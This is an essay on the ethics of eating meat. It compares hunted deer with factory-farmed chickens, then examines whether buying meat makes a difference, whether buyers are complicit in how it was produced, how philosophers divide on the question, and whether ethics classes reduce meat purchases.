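The deer seems to have a better life than the broiler chicken, but nobody has measured whether the good in the deer's life outweighs the bad. Many fawns die in their first year. Hunters don't cause the deer's hunger, whereas breeders and farmers cause much of the broiler's lameness, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the deer's life is good overall.

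Hunters often say that a bullet is kinder than starvation. This is a good point about a deer that would have starved that winter, but a healthy young doe may lose several years of life by being shot. If the herd is short of food, her death might save another deer by leaving more to eat, but it may save none where food is plentiful.

### How cleanly hunters kill

Most hunters aim at the chest because it is the largest vital target. An animal shot there bleeds until its brain fails, which takes longer in larger animals. *Defining animal welfare standards in hunting* (Stokke, Arnemo and colleagues, 2018) reports that a moose collapses about 10 seconds after a bullet goes through its heart and about 30 seconds after one goes through both lungs. Only severe damage to the brain or upper spinal cord causes instant unconsciousness, and a hunter who aims there is more likely to miss.

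The best evidence on ordinary rifle hunting in Britain comes from *Factors Associated with Shooting Accuracy and Wounding Rate* (Aebischer, Wheatley and Rose, 2014). For this study, 102 stalkers anonymously recorded what happened each time they shot at a deer. Of 2,281 first shots, 2,026 killed the deer within two minutes, 102 missed and 153 wounded it. The stalkers killed 125 of the wounded deer with another shot, and 28 escaped.

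These stalkers were volunteers, recruited mainly through the British Deer Society, and may have been more careful than most. They may also have recorded some hits as misses. If every deer they thought they had missed was wounded, their first shots would have wounded 17 per cent of the red deer they fired at and 3 per cent of the much smaller muntjac.

The stalkers could have avoided some of the wounding. Allowing for other differences, hurried shots that hit a deer killed it outright about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when the stalker had plenty of time. An unsteady position made a similar difference. In *The Hunt for Kinder Practices*, a Belgian study of wild boar hunting, interviewees also stressed waiting until the animal is calm, still and well positioned.

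Professional culling can be more reliable. Forsyth, Bengsen and colleagues (2025), in *Rifles and shotguns have similar animal welfare outcomes during aerial culling*, studied the shooting of 390 fallow deer from a helicopter in Australia. None escaped, and 95 per cent were insensible within 43 seconds of the first shot. A vet examined 76 of the deer on the ground and found them all dead. But the chase could last nearly ten minutes, and one deer took fourteen shots. One marksman did all the shooting and had already killed more than 45,000 animals, so the results may not apply to less experienced shooters.

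Results for bows vary much more. *Wounding Rates of White-tailed Deer with Traditional Archery Equipment* (Ditchkoff, Welch and colleagues, 1998) reports on 80 radio-collared bucks at an army ammunition plant in Oklahoma, where hunters used only longbows and recurve bows. Hunters hit 22 bucks and recovered 11. Of the other 11, eight survived, mostly with flesh wounds, and three died of abdominal wounds, two within a day and one after five to seven days.

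*A Comparative Study on the Effectiveness of Fixed Blade and Mechanical Broadheads* (Pedersen, Berry and Bossart, 2014) used 24 seasons of hunters' reports from a naval base in Maryland, where bowhunters had to pass a shooting test every year. The hunters used crossbows or compound bows, which have pulleys and are easier to aim. In *Efficiency of Archery Hunting for White-tailed Deer on Medway Plantation*, experienced archers in South Carolina shot from raised stands over corn feeders and used a tracking dog if the deer did not fall within sight. *Effektiviteten af buejagt* (Kanstrup, Balsby and Sonne, 2022) analysed reports from a four-year Danish trial of bowhunting.

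| Study | Weapon | Evidence | Deer hit | Hit but not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aebischer and colleagues | Rifle | Hunters' reports | 2,179 | 1.3% |
| Forsyth and colleagues | Rifle or shotgun from a helicopter | Vet on board | 390 | 0% |
| Ditchkoff and colleagues | Traditional bow | Radio collars | 22 | 50% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Compound bow or crossbow | Hunters' reports | 1,296 | 16% |
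| *Efficiency of Archery Hunting* | Bow, with tracking dog | Hunters' questionnaires | 61 | 2% |
| Kanstrup and colleagues | Bow | Hunters' reports | 282 | 8–9% |

The last column does not show how many deer died. Only the Oklahoma researchers followed the bowhunters' lost deer, and most of those deer survived. A deer that survives may still suffer, and *Animal Welfare in Predator Control* notes that a lightly wounded animal can take days or weeks to die or recover.

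Kanstrup and colleagues found that deer ran further after being hit by an arrow than by a bullet, but concluded that no study had measured the effectiveness of bowhunting in a scientifically robust way. *Finnish Study Puts Bow Hunting on Par with Rifle Hunting*, from the European hunters' federation FACE, reports that 130 deer killed with bows ran almost exactly as far on average as 100 killed with rifles. But this comparison leaves out wounded deer that got away, which are the main worry about bows. RSPCA Australia objects in *Why do some recreational hunters use a bow and arrow* that animals hit by arrows remain conscious while they bleed to death. The same is true of animals shot in the chest with a rifle, so the stronger objection is that bowhunters seem to lose more of the deer they hit.

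### The same weight of meat

Forsyth and colleagues weighed 57 of the fallow deer, which averaged 68.5 kilograms. Stokke and colleagues put the carcass at 52 per cent of live weight for roe deer and moose, and fallow deer are probably similar. American broilers averaged 3.02 kilograms in November 2025, according to USDA's *Poultry Slaughter* (2025), and its totals imply that about 76 per cent of a bird's live weight is ready to cook. The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, puts the average age at slaughter in 2010 at 47 days.

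| | Fallow deer | Broilers |
|---|---|---|
| Live weight per animal | 68.5 kg | 3.02 kg |
| Carcass per animal | 68.5 × 0.52 = 35.6 kg | 3.02 × 0.76 = 2.30 kg |
| Animals for 35.6 kg of carcass | 1 | 35.6 ÷ 2.30 = 15.5 |
| Days of confinement | 0 | 15.5 × 47 = about 730 |

One deer therefore supplies as much meat as fifteen or sixteen chickens, which spend a combined two years in sheds. About 4 per cent of broilers die before slaughter, which brings the number of chickens to about 16. Hunters also kill some deer that they never find. In the Oklahoma study, three such deer died for every eleven that the hunters recovered, so they killed about 1.3 deer for each one recovered.

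The number of chickens a hunted animal replaces depends heavily on its size. The fallow deer in the Australian sample were mostly adult males. A roe deer of 25 kilograms would replace fewer than six chickens, while a moose of 400 kilograms would replace about 90. A pheasant provides less meat than a broiler. In Britain, gamekeepers rear and release tens of millions of pheasants a year for shooting, and those birds are not wild in the relevant sense.

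The Welfare Footprint Project estimates that a conventional broiler endures 50 hours of disabling pain, or about 775 hours for 15.5 birds. The three Oklahoma bucks that died unrecovered lived for at most 216 hours in total after being hit, or about 20 hours for each of the eleven deer that hunters recovered. This figure excludes the time the recovered deer took to die and any suffering of deer that survived being hit. Even if the chickens suffered only a tenth as much as the project estimates, hunting the deer would probably still have caused less suffering.

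### How much meat the wild could supply

Hunting could replace very little farmed meat. Aebischer and colleagues cite an annual cull in England of 70,000 to over 100,000 deer. If 100,000 deer each yielded 35.6 kilograms of meat, they would supply about 60 grams a year for each person in England. That yield is generous because many of the deer are smaller species, such as roe deer and muntjac.

American hunters kill roughly six million white-tailed deer a year, which might replace 93 million broilers. That is less than four days' supply, because American slaughterhouses killed 175 million broilers in a single week of September 2025, according to USDA's *Weekly Young Chickens Slaughtered Under Federal Inspection* (2025). Killing all of the country's 30 million or so white-tailed deer would replace less than three weeks' supply.

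Eating every wild land mammal on Earth would supply the world with meat for less than two weeks. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that these animals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total, only part of which is meat, while people produce around 350 million tonnes of meat a year.

Game is scarce, so most people who want to stop eating factory-farmed meat will have to eat something else. This scarcity is not an objection to an individual hunter, just as the scarcity of wild mushrooms is not an objection to picking some.

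### Animals killed in crop fields

Growing plants also kills animals. The American animal scientist Steven Davis argued in 2003 that people who want to cause the least harm should eat grass-fed cattle as well as plants. He used studies of mice in British cereal fields and rats in Hawaiian sugar cane to estimate that growing crops kills about 15 small animals per hectare each year, and assumed that pasture kills half as many. If Americans used all 120 million hectares of their cropland to grow plants for people, 1.8 billion animals would die each year. If they turned half of it into pasture, 1.35 billion would die.

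Gaverick Matheny replied the same year that Davis should have compared amounts of food instead of areas of land. A hectare of soya and maize yields about 1,000 kilograms of protein, but a hectare of pasture yields about 100 kilograms as beef. Someone who eats 20 kilograms of protein a year needs 0.02 hectares of crops or 0.2 hectares of pasture. At Davis's rates, 0.3 field animals die on the cropland, while 1.5 die on the pasture as well as the cattle.

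In 2018, Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey found that the available studies, taken at face value, implied more than seven billion animal deaths a year in American crop farming, but they gave reasons to think this figure was much too high. In the British study, the combine harvester killed only one of 33 mice with radio collars. Predators killed many of the others after the harvest removed their cover, and people can disagree about whether the farmer is responsible for those deaths. Fischer and Lamey concluded that a reliable total is very hard to produce.

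A 35.6-kilogram deer carcass contains perhaps 6 kilograms of protein. On Matheny's figures, growing that much protein as soya and maize takes 0.006 hectares and kills about 0.09 field animals, so shooting the deer causes more deaths unless crops kill at least eleven times as many animals per hectare as Davis estimates. For a 400-kilogram moose, hunting and growing crops cause equal deaths if crops kill about 28 animals per hectare, which is much more plausible. People who hunt very large animals may therefore cause fewer deaths than vegans, if insects don't count.

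The deaths of animals in crop farming don't help to defend eating chicken, because broiler feed comes mostly from crops. At the National Chicken Council's rate of 1.92 kilograms of feed per kilogram of live weight, the 15.5 broilers ate about 90 kilograms of feed.

### The case for hunting

Tovar Cerulli, an American writer and former vegan, took up hunting partly because he learned that farmers killed deer and woodchucks to protect the kind of vegetables he ate, as he describes in *The Mindful Carnivore* (2012). Since animals were going to die for his food anyway, he wanted to take responsibility for some of the killing. This attitude is admirable, and it contrasts with the Nebraska slaughterhouse where 120 workers could leave the killing to one man. But it benefits the deer only if it makes the hunter take more care.

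The British philosopher Roger Scruton denied that animals have rights, because they cannot have duties, but he thought that people should not be cruel to them. He defended fox hunting on the grounds that wild animals usually die badly anyway and that people who love hunting protect the woods and hedges where their quarry lives. He thought it would be vicious to enjoy the fox's suffering, but that hunters enjoy the chase. His argument about welfare supports shooting better than hunting with hounds. Aarnio and Aaltola cite research that found signs of extreme stress in deer hunted with hounds, while a competent stalker can shoot a deer before it knows he is there.

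The American philosopher Charles List, in *Hunting, Fishing, and Environmental Virtue* (2013), argues that hunting and fishing can teach people to care for the land. He draws on the conservationist Aldo Leopold, a hunter himself, who thought people should see themselves as members of a community that includes soil, water, plants and animals. American hunters also pay for conservation through licences and a federal tax on guns and ammunition. But people can learn to love a marsh by watching its ducks. Even if killing a duck teaches something that watching cannot, List still needs to show that the lesson justifies the killing.

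### Objections to hunting

Regan, who wanted an end to sport hunting, objected in particular to managing wild animals as a crop, in which officials calculate how many animals hunters can kill each year without reducing the population. In his view, a healthy herd does not compensate the individual deer that a hunter shoots. Scruton's reply that only beings with duties can have rights would also deny rights to babies. A utilitarian can accept painless hunting more easily than Regan can, but only after counting what the deer loses by dying.

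Others object to killing for pleasure. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that a hunter does not hunt in order to kill but "kills in order to have hunted". The deer loses the same life whatever the hunter enjoys, but his pleasure matters if it is his reason for killing. A hunter who would be just as happy stalking deer with a camera has no need to shoot them. If he would be less happy, he wants a death, or at least the meat, as well as a walk in the woods. A hunter who eats what he kills is no worse in this respect than a diner who orders steak because it tastes good.

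Hunters can also orphan young animals. In the Australian cull, the marksman shot dependent fawns before their mothers, and if he shot a doe, the crew searched nearby for her fawn so that he could shoot it too. This spares fawns from starving but increases the number of deaths. Closed seasons help by protecting mothers while their young are smallest, but they don't fully solve the problem, since researchers on the Scottish island of Rum found that young red deer that lose their mothers are more likely to die.

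Hunting's effects on other wild animals are largely unknown. Aarnio and Aaltola cite studies that found signs of stress in hunted populations of wolves and red deer, and found that moose disturbed by hunters used more energy and had less time to feed. But fewer deer may mean more food for each survivor and more undergrowth for birds. Whether that is good overall depends on how many animals there would be and whether their lives would be worth living. This uncertainty weakens any confident claim that hunting helps or harms wild animals.

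### Whether understanding prey shows respect

Some deer hunters blow a call that sounds like a fawn in distress, and a doe may come to find it. The hunter knows enough about her mind to use her care for her young against her. A defender of hunting might say that he at least takes her seriously as a creature with a life of her own, as nobody does for one hen among 25,000. This is partly right, because respecting an animal's interests requires knowing what they are. But knowing them doesn't show respect, since a con man also studies his victims closely.

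Whether this knowledge makes a hunter more culpable than a farmer who negligently never asks what his hens feel depends on how the hunter uses it. If he knows that a hurried shot may leave a deer wounded for days and fires anyway, he is reckless. But the deer benefits if his knowledge leads him to wait for a better shot, or to track a deer he has hit.

Aarnio and Aaltola studied how two Finnish and two British hunting organisations described animals on their websites in 2021 and 2022. The descriptions mostly covered appearance, habitat, diet and breeding, or how to kill and cook the animal, and almost never mentioned thoughts or feelings. When they mentioned animals' senses or intelligence, it was usually as a practical difficulty. The Finnish Hunters' Association, for example, said that a fox's intelligence makes it hard to catch. The Countryside Alliance, a British group, denied that wild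 animals can experience fear, with the possible exception of primates, whales and dolphins.

Aarnio and Aaltola think the omissions are strategic, because a reader who never hears about an animal's mind is less likely to ask whether killing it is wrong. The evidence for that motive is weak, because the researchers did not compare the hunters' websites with any others, and a birdwatcher's field guide may also leave out what birds feel. The Countryside Alliance's denial is much stronger evidence, since it appeared in a booklet making the case for hunting. It is also an odd belief for hunters, because stalkers spend much of their time trying not to frighten deer.

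All four organisations told hunters to respect animals. Aarnio and Aaltola found that this meant avoiding unnecessary pain, hunting sustainably, using the carcass, or not upsetting other people nearby. Only avoiding unnecessary pain does much for the animal a hunter is about to shoot. Using every part of a deer, for example, avoids waste only after the deer has died.

A careful shot is better than a careless one, but if a deer has a claim not to be killed for a meal the hunter could do without, even the most careful shot fails to respect that claim. If the hunter's family would otherwise go hungry, a careful shot may be all the respect that anyone could reasonably ask.

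## Whether wrongs in producing meat make eating it wrong

A hunter kills the deer he eats, but when a shopper buys a chicken, other people have already bred, crowded and killed it. Not buying it would not bring it back to life, so even if those people acted wrongly, the shopper may not have.

Even if producing meat is wrong, it does not follow without a further premise that eating it is wrong. The American philosopher James Rachels thought this objection too feeble to explain why anyone resists the argument for vegetarianism. Doggett, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that it is clearly correct as a point of logic. Philosophers disagree about what the further premise should be. Some appeal to the effects of buying meat, others to the buyer's complicity in the wrong.

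### Whether one purchase makes a difference

Buying chicken presumably leads farmers to raise more chickens. But a farm with 100,000 birds will not raise one more because of one sale.

Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan use probabilities to answer the objection that a single purchase makes no difference. Suppose a shop orders 20 more chickens each time it sells 20. Nineteen purchases out of twenty change nothing, and the other triggers an order for 20 birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the shop has sold has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering the order. The expected effect of her purchase, meaning the average over all the possibilities, is 1/20 × 20 = 1 bird. The result is the same for an order of any size N, since (1/N) × N = 1.

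Norcross applied the same reasoning to the whole industry. Suppose the industry cuts production only when 10,000 people give up chicken, each of whom ate 25 birds a year. Each person who gives up chicken then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, so the expected number spared is 25 a year. Norcross admitted 10,000 was a guess, but thought the true number did not matter.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, objects that the chance of making a difference need not be close to 1 in N. He imagines Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month for years and always prints 20,000. He would print 25,000 next month only if he sold more than 18,000 this month. A buyer makes a difference only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt, which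 is extremely unlikely. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected number of extra shirts printed because of one purchase would be five millionths.

Budolfson thinks the meat trade resembles Richard's business. Farms, slaughterhouses, wholesalers and shops all have some slack, which may absorb a small change in sales before it reaches the farm. Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, adds that if one butcher orders less, the distributor may find another customer and the farm may raise as many animals as before.

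Slack has this effect only if firms ignore ordinary changes in sales, as Richard does. A shop that always orders 10 per cent more chicken than it sold last week also wastes a lot, but each extra sale raises its next order by 1.1 birds. Richard can afford to ignore his sales because his shirts cost almost nothing, whereas a grocer who did the same would regularly pay for chicken that rots.

*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) starts from the fact that production clearly responds to large changes in demand. When restaurants closed early in the Covid-19 pandemic, one American company was destroying 750,000 unhatched eggs a week. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk estimate that each additional chicken people buy leads farmers to produce about 0.76 more. The figure is below 1 because extra demand raises the price slightly, so other shoppers buy less. Likewise,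 if one person stops buying chicken, the price falls slightly and others eat some of what she would have eaten. Norwood and Lusk's figures for other foods range from 0.56 for milk to 0.91 for eggs. All these figures are approximate because they are calculated from estimates of how buyers and farmers respond to prices.

On this estimate, a million extra purchases scattered across the United States in a week would add about 760,000 birds, an average of 0.76 per purchase. If some purchases add almost nothing, others must add more than 0.76. A shopper usually has no reason to think hers is one of those that add almost nothing, though an employee who knows exactly when her shop reorders might.

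Budolfson can reply that shoppers know sales usually stay within the range that firms expect. In an example from the philosopher Andrew Chignell, a restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month and cuts the order by 5,000 only if monthly sales fall below 19.9 million sandwiches, which has not happened for ten years. But Isaacs and colleagues calculate that even there, buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches adds more than 0.08 of a chicken to the chain's orders on average, because ten steady years do not make a fall next month very improbable. A longer record would make the effect smaller. Trammell argues in *Ethical Consumerism* that the effect doesn't vanish in a huge market, because although one person's effect on the price shrinks as the market grows, more people respond to that price.

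The causal argument therefore still holds, but it rests on a claim about how markets work rather than on Norcross and Kagan's arithmetic. If production falls by 0.76 chickens for each one not bought, a person who gives up 25 chickens a year spares about 19. The Welfare Footprint Project estimates that each bird suffers 50 hours of disabling pain, so this prevents about 950 hours. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that her purchases have no effect should still expect to spare about two birds and prevent 95 hours of such pain a year.

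Causing wrongdoing can't always be wrong. A waiter may spend his tip on chicken, but few people think the diner should therefore withhold it. She can defend the tip by saying that only a little of it will go on chicken, that the waiter has a claim to it, and that he chooses whether to buy chicken. These are reasons to tip despite the effect, and they don't help someone who buys the chicken herself.

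### Benefiting, taking part and refusing support

Budolfson also points out that farmers could deliberately waste more animals until no single purchase had any effect. If buying meat were wrong only because of its effects, this worse behaviour would make it acceptable to buy from them. Philosophers who find this implausible look for a link between eating meat and the wrongs of producing it that does not depend on a purchase making a difference.

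In an example Doggett adapts from Tristram McPherson, Alma runs a restaurant as a vanity project and keeps her brilliant chef captive. She would serve the same meals no matter how many people came, and she burns the takings. Eating there does nothing to prolong the chef's captivity, yet most people would think it wrong.

Two cases count against the explanation that the diners act wrongly because they benefit from a wrong. In another of Doggett's examples, Bob and Cece meet in a support group after a terrorist bomb injures them both, fall in love and live more happily than before. They benefit from the bombing without doing anything wrong. And a diner whom Alma's food makes violently ill gains nothing, though going there still seems wrong.

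A second explanation is that the diners take part in the wrong. If several people are beating a man, someone who joins in wrongs him even if one more blow makes no difference to his injuries. But it is hard to say what counts as joining in. Jain monks avoid boiling water because it kills tiny organisms, but they drink water that lay supporters have boiled for them. It is unclear whether the monks take part in the killing, and Doggett worries that talk of taking part may only draw attention to the gap between producing and consuming.

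Budolfson argued in *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?* (2015) that rights-based arguments such as Regan's also work only if eating meat makes a difference to animals. If a purchase changes neither what a farm produces nor what it earns, it is hard to see how the buyer supports the farm.

Perhaps people take part in a wrong only if it was done in order to supply them. Alma holds her chef so that people will come and eat, and a chicken company crowds its birds so that people will buy them cheaply. Shoppers who know this and buy the birds are doing what the company planned for them to do, whether or not their own money makes a difference. The bomber did not plant the bomb so that Bob and Cece would meet, so on this test they take no part in the bombing. The test fits the examples, but it leaves open how serious the wrong is. Taking part without making any difference seems a much smaller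 wrong than causing 950 hours of pain.

Others accuse meat eaters of free-riding. Barrett and Raskoff argue that a large enough group of people who refuse to buy meat could change production, and that those who don't join them wrongly benefit from their efforts. But a meat eater who doesn't care about chickens gains little from other people's restraint, apart from slightly lower chicken prices.

A third explanation is that buying a product may express support for how it was made, or at least indifference, and a decent person would refuse to express either. The objection is that what an act expresses depends on who sees it and where. Someone who eats bacon alone expresses nothing to anyone. In India, where Hindu mobs have murdered Muslims accused of eating beef, refusing to eat it could look like support for the mobs. An attitude can be bad even if nobody sees it, but then the fault seems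 to lie in having the attitude, and people can eat meat without having it.

Some philosophers conclude that none of these links holds. Podgorski argues that if eating meat is wrong only when it harms animals, eating even factory-farmed meat is permissible, because the producers do the harm. On such views, people who object to industrial farming might still have a duty to campaign against it. Loren Lomasky defends eating meat as a great good, both for its taste and for its place in culture. A host who has spent hours cooking a chicken does have some claim on a guest. But if cultural value could justify any harm, it would also excuse traditions that nearly everyone condemns.

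### Particular cases

The argument that wrongs in producing meat make eating it wrong is clearest for supermarket chicken. It comes from the kind of farming that causes the most suffering per kilogram, buying it probably leads to more such farming, and companies produce it specifically for these buyers. Someone who rejects every argument about complicity still has to answer the causal argument.

Buying free-range lamb leads farmers to raise and kill more lambs, so the link to production is as strong as it is for factory-farmed meat. Whether the farmer does wrong depends on how the lamb lives and what it loses by dying. The buyer also has to know how it lived. According to Abbate, American producers could define "humane" for themselves, and officials approved the label by checking documents the producers supplied, without visiting the farm. Abbate also warns against arguing that a farm is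 acceptable because others are worse, since torturing someone for 20 hours is still wrong even though torturing him for 24 is worse.

A man who shoots the deer he eats is also the producer, so any wrong in producing the meat is his own. For someone who buys venison, the effect of the purchase depends on why the deer are shot. Foresters who cull deer to protect young trees decide how many to shoot by the state of the trees, so her purchase hardly affects the number. But if a dealer pays hunters for each carcass, her purchase may lead to another death.

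Drivers do not hit animals to supply people with meat, and eating roadkill does not lead to more collisions. None of the links therefore counts against eating it, though Diamond could still object to seeing a fellow creature as food. The American philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued that opponents of needless harm ought to eat large animals killed on the road, because this replaces crops whose harvesting kills field animals. The number of field animals spared is probably small. On Matheny's figures, producing a deer's worth of protein from soya and maize kills about 0.09 field animals.

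Leftovers are similar if people would otherwise throw them away. But a caterer who sees an empty tray of chicken sandwiches may order more next time, and a friend who sees a guest enjoy the last of the roast may buy a bigger one. A person who takes food from a supermarket's bins after closing time gives the supermarket no such reason to order more.

Some people have no good alternative. A mother does nothing wrong by buying eggs when her small children need them and she can't afford an adequate substitute, even if her purchases lead a farmer to cage another hen. But her need doesn't excuse a farmer who could give the hen more space at a price she could still pay. Many people have a good alternative only some of the time. Someone who works nights may have a good excuse for a chicken sandwich at three in the morning but none for the chicken he roasts on Sunday.

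### How philosophers divide

In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, asked philosophers whether it is permissible to eat animals or animal products "in ordinary circumstances". Its *Survey Results* report the answers of 1,764 people. About 48 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that both are permissible, 26 per cent thought that only animal products are, and 18 per cent thought that neither is. So about 45 per cent opposed eating animals. Respondents could favour more than one answer. Among those who chose only one, 47 per cent thought eating animals permissible and 40 per cent opposed it.

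The division is not mainly about whether animals have minds. On another question in the survey, 89 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that cats are conscious, and 65 per cent said the same of fish. The question about eating did not distinguish between a supermarket chicken and a hunted deer.

More recent surveys distinguished factory-raised meat from humanely raised meat. *The Scope of Moral Disagreement and the Conciliationist Case for Moral Skepticism* reports Mark Boespflug's surveys of 364 philosophers, mostly ethicists, and of 48 ethicists from randomly chosen American departments. The dominant view in both groups was that eating factory-raised meat is wrong. The first group's views on humanely raised meat were very different from its views on factory-raised meat. That group volunteered through philosophy blogs and the second was small, so neither survey gives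 a precise figure for the profession.

Philosophers' opinions about eating meat seem to affect their diets less than one might expect. *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?*, a summary by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, describes a survey of professors. Almost 60 per cent of ethicists thought eating mammals was wrong, compared with just under 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19.6 per cent of professors in other subjects. The three groups differed much less in how much meat they ate.

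### Whether the arguments change what people buy

This finding led the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who co-wrote the survey, to doubt that a class on the subject would change what students eat. Singer and Brad Cokelet, who had taught such classes, expected that it would. To test this, the three divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer 2020, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*). One group read Rachels's case for vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film. The other did the same with material on giving to charity.

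Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. The fall lasted at least several weeks and came from many students buying a little less meat, with only one student seeming to have become a vegetarian.

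Schwitzgebel was therefore wrong about the receipts, but the experiment leaves some doubts. The researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for one restaurant, and in both groups about 10 per cent of those who used one bought a meal without meat. But only a third of the students used their vouchers, too few to detect a modest effect. All the teachers of the meat sessions were vegetarians, so students may have responded to their example. Opinions also predicted purchases only weakly (a correlation of -0.13), and some students may have replaced meat with snacks instead of vegetarian meals.

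In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), 730 students read and discussed Rachels's article, and half of them also watched a film with footage of factory farms. According to Faunalytics, 39 per cent pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and 85 per cent of them later said they had kept the pledge. The share who pledged ranged from zero in some discussion groups to 81 per cent in one, and the teachers suspected social pressure. The researchers had receipts for only 113 students. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of their purchases, while a comparison group's purchases did not change.

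Meta-analyses suggest that effects like these are hard to achieve elsewhere. *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Maya Mathur and colleagues, 2021) combined 100 studies and found that such appeals made people about 22 per cent more likely to eat less meat or intend to. Most of the studies relied on what people said shortly afterwards. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Mathur, 2025) included only randomised trials that measured what people ate or bought at least a day later, which left 41 studies with about 87,000 participants. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, so a typical treated person ate less meat than about 53 per cent of untreated people, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

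The Riverside students may have been unusually easy to persuade. They were Californians in their first philosophy courses, and they spent an hour arguing about meat with a vegetarian teacher, whereas many other studies only showed people a leaflet or a sign.
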